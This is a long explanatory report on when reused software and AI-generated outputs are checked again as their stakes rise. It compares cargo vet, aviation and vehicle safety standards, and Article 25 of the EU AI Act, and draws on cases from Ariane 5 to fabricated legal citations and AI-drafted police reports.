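A team can let a crate pass without anyone reading the code by declaring that it trusts the publisher's releases of that crate to meet a criterion. Mozilla cautions that the publisher has no say in this declaration and may not have written or reviewed everything in the release. These entries need an expiry date. Organizations can similarly vouch for all their own releases of a crate for up to a year at a time, but one command renews the entry. If date-table had either kind of entry at the safe-to-deploy level, moving it into the product would not prompt a new review of its code.

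The program also compares only the criteria labels and ignores the notes. In an older entry, Mozilla marked the crate bhttp as safe-to-deploy but warned in the notes that one feature was "not suited for deployment in real applications". The check would still pass for a product that used that feature. The program also can't assess the quality of an audit. Mozilla warns that there is "no real way to check their work" when people submit audits, and advises projects to accept them only from known and trusted people. LWN's *Vetting the cargo* similarly notes that the tool can keep track of audits but can't do the work of understanding the code.

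The most serious gap in cargo vet for AI-generated code is that it mainly checks crates from the public registry. By default, it does not require audits of a project's own code or of crates from private registries and local folders. If the developer pasted the date function into the insurance service, the dependency graph would not change and the check would pass. Cargo vet would still not require an audit if the reporting team published the function as a crate on the company's private registry. Mozilla reasons that an organization already vouches for code it wrote and should review it by other means. That reasoning is less convincing when an AI agent wrote the code and one analyst tried it on 40 rows.

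If a local crate has the same name and version as a public one, cargo vet requires the team to state whether to audit it as outside code. But cargo vet has no digest of the contents of a copy in a local folder, so it requires an audit only of the published version, not of the team's changes.

Suppose half of a company's escalations appear in the dependency graph and the other half happen through copying. Developers respond to a blocked change with a real audit 70% of the time and an exemption the rest of the time, and 30% of those who copy code test it anyway. Trigger reliability is then 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 50%. In the earlier cost example, with a possible loss of $250,000, waiting was cheaper than checking early only if trigger reliability exceeded 53%. Waiting would therefore not be cheaper here, even though the gate blocks every unaudited escalation that appears in the dependency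 graph.

### Software that moves to another aircraft

Aviation has a more demanding version of the same rule. The standard DO-178C assigns airborne software a level according to what could happen if it failed, from A for catastrophic failures to E for those with no effect on safety. Higher levels require more evidence. At level C, for example, tests have to run every statement in the program. At level A, they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Software approved at level C may be good enough for level A, but its approval doesn't include all the evidence that level A requires.

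Section 12.1 of DO-178C covers previously developed software, including software that moves to a new aircraft. The safety assessment of the new installation, rather than the old approval, determines the software's level, which reflects how serious a failure would be in the new aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) lays out the steps for software approved under earlier versions of the standard.

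The applicant first reviews the software's service history and resolves any safety problems, then compares the software's old level with the one the new installation needs. For instance, software developed to Level 2 under the older standard DO-178A is acceptable for today's levels B, C and D but not for A. If the old level is too low, the applicant has to bring the development processes and evidence up to the required standard, even if the code stays the same. If the level is high enough and the code needs no changes, the original approval can serve for the new installation. If the code needs changes, the applicant analyzes their effects to decide what to verify again.

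The FAA has separate guidance for components that several companies may reuse, such as operating systems and software libraries. Under FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), the component's developer states its intended use, limitations and software level. For every applicable objective in the standard, the developer also explains how much of the work is complete and which assumptions that work depends on. The date function is not aviation software, but an analyst could describe the February check in the same format:

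| Information the FAA asks for | Possible entry for the date function |
|---|---|
| Objective | The function returns the correct end date |
| Credit sought | Partial |
| Assumptions | Start dates fall between March and December, and a person reads each row before acting |
| Means of compliance | Comparison of 40 rows with the ledger, with the script and results attached |
| Remaining activities | Test start dates in January and February |

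The next user can't claim credit for an objective unless the assumptions hold. The insurance service receives dates from the whole year and nobody reads its results, so neither assumption holds and the February check earns no credit. Under the FAA's format, the insurance developer has to show that the old check still applies, whereas with an ordinary verification record the developer can overlook the difference between the two uses.

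The FAA issues an acceptance letter for a component after certifying the first product that uses it. In the letter, the FAA lists the assumptions, limitations and known problems, and must emphasize that acceptance in one project "is not approval in any other project". Later users can often avoid another FAA review of the component's data, but only if the component is unchanged, its use stays within the limitations, and no new concerns arise. They also have to consider questions that the original developer could not answer, such as how much to verify again on a different processor. This matters because reuse can go badly wrong when developers fail to write down an assumption, as happened with the Ariane 5 rocket.

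The guidance also covers how to find later users when a fault appears. The developer keeps a list of every company that buys or uses the component, and users report problems in service to both the developer and the certification authority. An official order to correct a safety defect in one aircraft system can make the component ineligible for reuse elsewhere. In the running example, the analyst has no list of later users and may never learn that the insurance service exists.

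The FAA still lists the 2004 guidance as active. Neither circular is compulsory, and a company can propose another way to meet the regulations. But it has to satisfy the FAA that it meets them before the FAA approves the aircraft or equipment. The company therefore has much less freedom than a software team that can write itself an exemption.

### Vehicle components built for an assumed use

Car suppliers often develop a component before they know which vehicle will contain it. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, calls such a component a "safety element out of context". A chip company might design a wheel-speed sensor by assuming how a braking system will use it and what the rest of the car will do if the sensor fails. The company writes down these assumptions, derives safety requirements from them, and tests the sensor against those requirements.

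The carmaker or system supplier that installs the sensor must check whether the sensor maker's assumptions hold in the vehicle. If the sensor maker assumed that a separate monitor would catch an implausible speed, and the new car has no such monitor, the old tests are not enough. The companies must analyze the mismatch and change the sensor, change the car or produce the missing evidence. ISO 26262 also calls for an impact analysis when an existing system goes into a different environment, even if nobody has altered the system.

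The standard ranks safety requirements from A to D, based on how badly people could be hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid harm. A sensor developed for level B can't simply take over a level D function. But unlike Biba's integrity labels, the standard sometimes lets engineers divide a level D requirement between two level B elements if they show that the two are sufficiently independent.

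The insurer could do the equivalent by calculating each cover date with two separately written functions and stopping if the results differed. This would catch the leap-day error if only one function simply added one to the year. Two functions from the same AI system could both make that mistake, so the insurer would also need evidence that the functions were independent.

Companies further along the supply chain are the main enforcers of ISO 26262, which is not a law. They can refuse a component that lacks the evidence they need.

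### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for listed purposes in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and certain safety components of regulated products. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider, even if another company built it. The new provider's duties include a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

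*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and uses it to build a tool that filters job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chat system a new purpose, even if the chat system itself stays the same. As with date-table, the new use triggers the rule.

Article 25 covers AI systems, not their individual outputs. The date function is ordinary code that an AI agent wrote, so moving it from the weekly report to the insurance service would not trigger the article. Reusing an AI-written report or proof for a more serious purpose would not by itself trigger it either.

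Schnurr's example of four AI systems in a hospital shows how a rule about systems may miss problems that their outputs can cause. One system estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. An update to the first system makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients but changes what a "high-risk" score means. The alarm system may then receive scores outside the range its maker tested, and it may perform worse. Yet the update, judged by itself, would probably not count as a substantial modification that requires a new assessment.

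It can also be unclear whether a purpose has changed. Schnurr considers it uncertain whether the rule applies when personnel staff use a general assistant to summarize applications but rank the candidates themselves. An AI agent with access to a company's systems is a harder case, because it might begin to contribute to a high-risk purpose without anyone deciding to use it that way. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on such questions.

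The original provider has to help the new one by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. This is close to a duty to hand over a verification record when the stakes rise. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A company can therefore avoid the duty by adding this restriction, and a customer who ignores the restriction has to carry out the new assessment with less information.

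The rule has yet to take effect for high-risk systems, so there is no experience yet of whether Article 25 leads companies to check again. Amendments to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that they delay Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 25 is in Section 3. These sections will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The second date is a year later than originally planned, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

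### What the rules have in common

All four rules rank uses or checks, require someone to declare the use, assign the comparison to a particular person or program, and give someone the power to refuse.

| | Cargo vet | Aviation | Vehicles | Article 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered scale | Safe-to-run, then safe-to-deploy | Levels E to A | Levels A to D | Not high-risk, then high-risk |
| Where the use is declared | Dependency list and project settings | Safety assessment of the new installation | Safety requirements of the new vehicle | Intended purpose of the AI system |
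| Who compares | A program, on each proposed change | The applicant, subject to the regulator's review | The company that installs the component | The company that changes the purpose |
| Who can block | The project's automatic checks | The certification authority | The carmaker | Authorities that enforce the Act |

Under these rules, the recipient must establish what the new use requires and then find evidence that meets it. None of them relies on a reader noticing that a record describes a less serious use. SLSA treats an approval the same way when code moves to another repository, though it does not rank the repositories by stakes.

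These rules can also fail to trigger a new check when the stakes rise within one broad category. Cargo vet's two criteria do not distinguish a shipped game from an insurance service, so a crate could move from one to the other without a new audit. Under the AI Act, a recruitment system stays in the high-risk category when its use expands from entry-level retail jobs to every job at a company. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this expansion requires a new assessment.

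Whoever declares the use may have a reason to understate it. The developer's team, for example, saves time if it calls the insurance service an internal tool. Under the AI Act, a provider can decide that its system isn't high-risk because the system does only preparatory work, but authorities can challenge that decision. Aviation has stronger protection because the regulator can examine the classification before approving the product. For similar protection, a company could have someone outside the developer's team set the level for each service.

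### The cost of checking again

The main objection to these rules is that people reuse software to save work, and a new check at every change of use reduces that saving. Mozilla says the main reason people do not ordinarily audit the open-source code they use is the amount of work involved. In its guidance, Chromium asks ChromeOS developers to contact a committee if they want to add code with roughly 10,000 or more lines to audit. The committee can help with the audits or grant temporary exemptions so that the process does not delay their work.

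The aviation industry had similar doubts. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) reported that companies were weighing the cost of the FAA's new method against still-uncertain benefits. The FAA expected the first project to need more resources and later ones fewer. A company that isn't sure anyone will reuse its component has little reason to pay the initial cost, just as the analyst had little reason to test leap day for a weekly report.

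The best reply is that users can share the work of checking. When Mozilla wrote its explanation of cargo vet, Firefox used 406 outside crates, the Rust compiler 357, and a program called Wasmtime 310. All three had 107 crates in common, and each project shared about half of its crates with at least one of the others. Ignoring differences between versions, the projects would need 1,073 audits if each worked alone but could manage with roughly 750 if they shared, about 30% fewer.

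Cargo vet supports this by letting a project import another organization's audits. Mozilla's *Importing Audits* calls it the fastest way to shorten a list of exemptions. Firefox imports audits from Google, the Bytecode Alliance (an industry group) and others. Imports do not pass automatically from one organization to the next, so each project has to choose whom to trust. Other tools can use the published audits too. *Cargo Sherlock* (2025) includes them when estimating how far a developer can trust a crate.

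Regulated industries save work by repeating only part of a check. Schnurr explains that under EU product law, a company that substantially modifies a product does not have to repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect. The FAA lets the developer of a reusable component complete some of the work once and leave only the rest to each new user. Both approaches depend on a record detailed enough to show which results still apply.

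Sharing works less well for much of what AI systems produce. Many companies use the same popular crate, but perhaps only one has this date function. Companies can also share security criteria more easily than judgments about whether a function is correct for insurance cover, because two insurers may define the end of a contract differently. Within one company, though, teams can share tests even if they can't rely on each other's results. Five teams that each spent $300 designing and running their own date test would spend $1,500 in total. If the first team saved a script that the other four could run on their own dates for $100 each, the total would be $700.

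## Case reports of outputs reused at higher stakes

Official documents on a few accidents and scandals show what can happen when no rule requires a new check, or when the rules don't cover the change that matters. The useful questions about each case are what somebody had checked, what record of it existed, how the use changed, and what led anyone to check again. The oldest case, a rocket failure in 1996, involves only human-written software but is unusually well documented.

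### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course less than a minute after launch and broke up. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to guidance software nearly the same as that on the earlier Ariane 4.

Part of that software aligned the rocket's motion sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that a late pause in the countdown would not force a long realignment. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the project kept it so that both rockets would have the same software. One value in the alignment calculation depended on horizontal speed. The software converted this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became too large and the conversion failed. The guidance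 unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier.

Engineers had examined this risk when they designed the software. They identified seven variables that could cause such a failure and protected four, leaving three unprotected to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. Their reasoning about the variable that failed was true for Ariane 4's flight path but not for Ariane 5's. The board found no evidence that anyone had used flight path data in the analysis.

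The board also found no direct reference to this reasoning in the source code. The project's partners had agreed on the assumption, but the amount of documentation left the assumption "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The unit's specification did not state any limits on its use.

Several decisions then kept anyone from testing the assumption. The partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's requirements, so the supplier did not test the unit on that path. The project had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because it considered them already fully qualified. The earlier approval helped prevent a test that could have exposed the error.

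After the accident, investigators ran the software with the actual flight path and reproduced the failure, which is strong evidence that the missing test would have caught it. The board also believed that a declared limit on the unit's use would have revealed the conflict with the new flight path. This is plausible, but the board was judging with hindsight, and the project team might have overlooked the declaration too.

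The stakes hardly changed, since a guidance failure could destroy either rocket, so a gate that compared only stakes would have accepted the software. A record of scope could have helped if it had given the range of horizontal speeds the analysis covered. The board recommended that the project identify the software's hidden assumptions and compare them with the equipment's limits. It also wanted reviewers to consider the substance of arguments instead of confirming that a verification had taken place, which is all a reader can confirm from a record marked only "PASSED".

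### Shahid v. Esaam

In June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial court's order because it relied on two court decisions that do not exist. According to Judge Watkins's opinion in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a woman had asked the trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before he notified her of the case by publication. His attorney's response cited seven cases, none of which seem to exist. Two of the seven then appeared in the order denying her request, and the same attorney seems to have prepared that order.

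The citations first supported one side's argument in the response, where the other side could challenge them, and then became the court's reasons in the order for leaving the divorce in place. The opinion does not describe any check of the citations at either stage, or any record of one. Even so, appeals courts normally presume that a trial court followed the law, especially when they have no transcript of the hearing. This presumption gave the order some of the effect of a verification record, although nobody had stated what they checked.

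The wife overcame the presumption by pointing out in her appeal that the two cases did not exist. She had a strong reason to look, and the check was easy because a legal citation gives the volume and page where a decision should be. The husband's attorney did not address the point and filed a brief with 15 citations, seven to nonexistent cases and four to real cases unrelated to the argument. The court ordered a new hearing and imposed the maximum penalty of $2,500 on the attorney.

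The court suspected that generative AI had produced the false citations, but it made no finding about who or what had put the two cases into the order, and it could "only speculate" that AI had prepared the appeal brief. The case is good evidence that an unchecked claim can gain authority when a court adopts it, but weaker evidence about AI.

California has since adopted a law, effective January 2027, that requires an attorney responsible for a court filing to personally verify every citation in it, whether or not AI supplied the citation, according to WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026). Filing triggers the check, much as moving a crate into a product does in cargo vet, but the attorney has to carry it out.

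### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system behind its penalties for welfare recipients. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that do not exist.

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that Australia's Department of Finance (2025) later released. DEWR had approved a ChatGPT-based tool for analyzing computer code after Deloitte submitted a proposal that covered the risks. Near the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used AI to shorten a court case summary and to "complete and format citations". They reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others.

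In correspondence released by DEWR (2025), a senior official disputed the claim in Deloitte's letter that the department knew what had caused the errors, objecting that Deloitte had never told it that AI was the cause. The official also noted that Deloitte had admitted not following its own policy on telling clients about AI use. DEWR's approval for code analysis was therefore no evidence that anyone had considered the risk to the references.

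DEWR looked at the footnotes before delivery. An email from 1 July in DEWR (2025) lists 12 "initial formatting issues", nine about broken links and three about page numbers. The citation for one of the invented books had no link, so a search for broken links could not expose it. Deloitte described its use of AI on the citations as a publishing task. Both organizations seem to have treated the references as a formatting issue, although readers would rely on them as evidence.

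The new check began when an outside welfare academic contacted a journalist, who questioned DEWR on 22 August. BABL AI's *Deloitte to Refund Part of $290,000 Government Contract After AI Errors Found* identifies the academic as Chris Rudge of Sydney University. The supposed author of two of the books had confirmed that neither existed. On 27 August, the journalist asked about a quotation that Deloitte had attributed to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judge's order, which had no such paragraphs.

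The DEWR documents also contain a table that marks each reference "Accurate" or "Review required". Of the first 45 entries for the final report, 13 needed review. Some of these had minor faults, such as a wrong date, but in four cases the checker could not find the source. The table is close to a proper verification record, but its notes mostly cover whether a source exists and whether its details are right, and seldom whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The journalist had also raised this last problem, about a real article that Deloitte cited under the wrong title.

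On 26 September, Deloitte sent DEWR a new version with corrected references, a revised summary of the court case, and an added disclosure about the AI tool for code analysis. The accompanying letter does not list any disclosure about the AI tools that had caused the errors. Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. BABL AI reported that DEWR had demanded repayment of the final installment of A$97,587.11 and that Deloitte agreed. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that the department replaced the September version in February 2026 to make more corrections.

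### AI-drafted police reports

Police reports often become more important after an officer writes them. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* explains that reports can influence whether prosecutors charge someone, what an officer remembers in court months or years later, and how investigators judge misconduct complaints. Products such as Axon's Draft One now draft reports from body camera audio for officers to edit and sign. In FlaglerLive's *AI-Written Police Reports Raise Concerns*, the law professor Andrew Ferguson points out that more than 95% of US criminal cases depend on plea bargaining, so a report may never be compared with what happened.

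California's Senate Bill 524, signed in October 2025, requires police reports written fully or partly by AI to name each AI program and state prominently that AI was used, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The police agency must keep the AI's first draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the report. The audit trail must identify the person who used the AI and any video or audio the AI drew on.

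The research paper *From Weapons to Events* (2026) lists what someone would need in order to contest an AI-generated claim in police evidence. SB 524 supplies part of it:

| What a challenger needs | What SB 524 requires |
|---|---|
| To know that AI generated the claim | A label on the whole report, and a first draft that can show which passages came from AI |
| The footage, and the part of it that the claim relies on | The identity of the footage, but not the relevant part |
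| The model version and a log of its output | The program's name and the first draft, but not the version |
| Error rates in similar conditions | Nothing |

The law requires agencies to keep the draft and the audit trail but sets no rule for when a defendant may see them. Its definition of AI covers systems that work from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it may not cover a general chatbot that an officer types notes into.

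The officer's signature covers every fact in the report but doesn't show whether the officer watched the footage or relied on memory. The Federation of American Scientists describes experiments at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced officers corrected reports with planted errors and missed many of them, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI text and were not on duty, so real reviews may be better. But in Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, a legal adviser to police chiefs warns that officers may stop reading closely after dozens of accurate drafts, which fits the results of the circuit-board experiment.

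A label at least gives readers information they can't get from the text. The ACLU describes a study in which 92 senior officers, with an average of 22 years' experience approving reports, did no better than chance at identifying which reports AI had helped write. They still rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate (*p* = 0.038), but accuracy was one of five ratings, so the difference is more likely to be due to chance than the p-value suggests.

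Officers can also separate the label from the text. Ferguson describes departments where officers pasted AI narratives into reports they presented as their own, bypassing the disclaimers and audit trails. Their chiefs did not know which reports AI had drafted.

Evidence on the effect of SB 524 is limited to how police departments have reacted. Fresno's department told KVPR that it already met several of the requirements and did not expect the rest to be very burdensome (*New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI*, 2025). San Diego's department barred officers from using AI to write reports, Police1 reported in *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing*. By July 2026 it was asking companies for information about such tools, according to the Los Angeles Times (*San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports*, 2026). These accounts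 do not measure whether the disclosures lead prosecutors, defense attorneys or judges to look at the footage more often.

### A disclosure that changed a decision

A disclosure affected a court's decision in Arizona in late 2026. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* describes two cases before Daniel Fenzel, a Maricopa County court commissioner who was deciding whether police had shown probable cause for an arrest.

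In the first, a state trooper had arrested someone for driving under the influence. The trooper's statement ended with a note that an AI tool called Truleo had helped to generate it and that all the facts came from the trooper's account. Fenzel pointed out that the original account was not included. He could not tell how much of the narrative AI had written, so he found no probable cause and released the suspect.

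The second report came from police in Gilbert. The officer disclosed using Draft One and confirmed reviewing the text in detail. Fenzel found probable cause for the misdemeanor charges but gave the evidence limited weight because the report did not explain how much AI had contributed. He found no probable cause for a felony charge, but mainly because the narrative itself described no specific threats.

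Fenzel considered the record in light of the decision he had to make and declined to rely fully on the report. But ABC15 does not mention anyone checking the recordings or asking the trooper for the original account, so this is an example of refusing a use rather than re-verifying. The trooper's statement may have been entirely accurate, in which case the disclosure led to the release of someone the police had good reason to hold.

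The case also shows a risk of disclosing only an artifact's origin. An officer who admits to using AI may have a report discounted, while one who pastes in the same text without a label may not. A more detailed record would reduce that penalty if it gave the court a reason to trust the text. The county attorney's office had already drafted language for officers to explain how they used AI. SB 524's first-draft rule would not have fully solved Fenzel's problem, because it preserves what the AI wrote first, and the officer's own account may never have been written down.

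### Where the chain broke

Of the six conditions for a record to bring about a new check, a different one was decisive in most of these cases:

| Case | Condition that failed | What prompted the later check or refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Noticing, because the reasoning was buried in documents, and comparing, because the specification had neither the old limits nor the new flight path | The loss of the rocket |
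| Shahid v. Esaam | Writing a record, since the opinion mentions no check of the citations | The wife's appeal |
| Deloitte's report | Writing a record, since Deloitte's letters describe a review but not which references it covered | An academic and a journalist |
| Pasted AI police narratives | Surviving copying | No later check reported |
| Arizona arrest reports | None for a refusal, though no new check followed | The disclosure on the report |

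The rise in stakes is also less clear in some of these cases than for the date function. The Deloitte report, for example, was always meant to advise a government, and only the role of the AI-completed citations changed. A better record might not have been necessary in the two cases of false citations, because anyone who looked for the sources could have found that they were missing. The leap-day error is harder to find, since a developer has to think of the right date to test.

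### Records that work without anyone noticing

Public cases provide very little evidence of how often records prompt new checks. Suppose two companies each reuse 1,000 artifacts at higher stakes, 3% of the artifacts contain a serious error, and a new check always finds it. The first company re-verifies 90% of them, so it fixes 27 errors and three take effect. The second re-verifies half, so it fixes 15 and another 15 take effect. If each company publishes a report on only one failure, both reports could describe an artifact that was checked for its old use and not re-verified for the new one. To tell the companies apart, a researcher would need to know how many artifacts each had reused at higher stakes and how many errors it caught.

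The Ariane inquiry mentions successes, which is rare. The board noted that reviews in a program of that size successfully handle "literally thousands of problems and potential failures", so one lost rocket does not show that the project's reviews usually failed. But the board did not count how many of those involved reused software or a written record, so the remark cannot be turned into a success rate.

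The available cases are also more likely to come from settings where someone has a reason to look for errors and the power to publish them. The wife in Georgia had an opponent, and Deloitte's report had expert readers outside the government, but the date function has no opponent or outside expert readers. If it gives a customer the wrong end date, the insurer may correct that one policy without learning where the function came from or that an analyst had checked it for a weekly report.

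Successful checks sometimes become public. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time*, describe an Australian test of Draft One on a past case. The draft stated that someone had previously threatened a woman's life, but in the body camera footage she said there had been no threats. An officer caught the error by comparing the draft with the footage. On an ordinary shift, the corrected sentence might have been the only record of that check.

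SB 524 could make such corrections visible because it requires agencies to keep the first draft along with the signed report. Researchers with access to both could count how often officers change a fact before signing, and could use the footage to estimate how many errors officers miss. To learn whether the record also leads to later checks, researchers would need to follow the same reports into charging decisions and plea negotiations and find out who went back to the footage before relying on a report.
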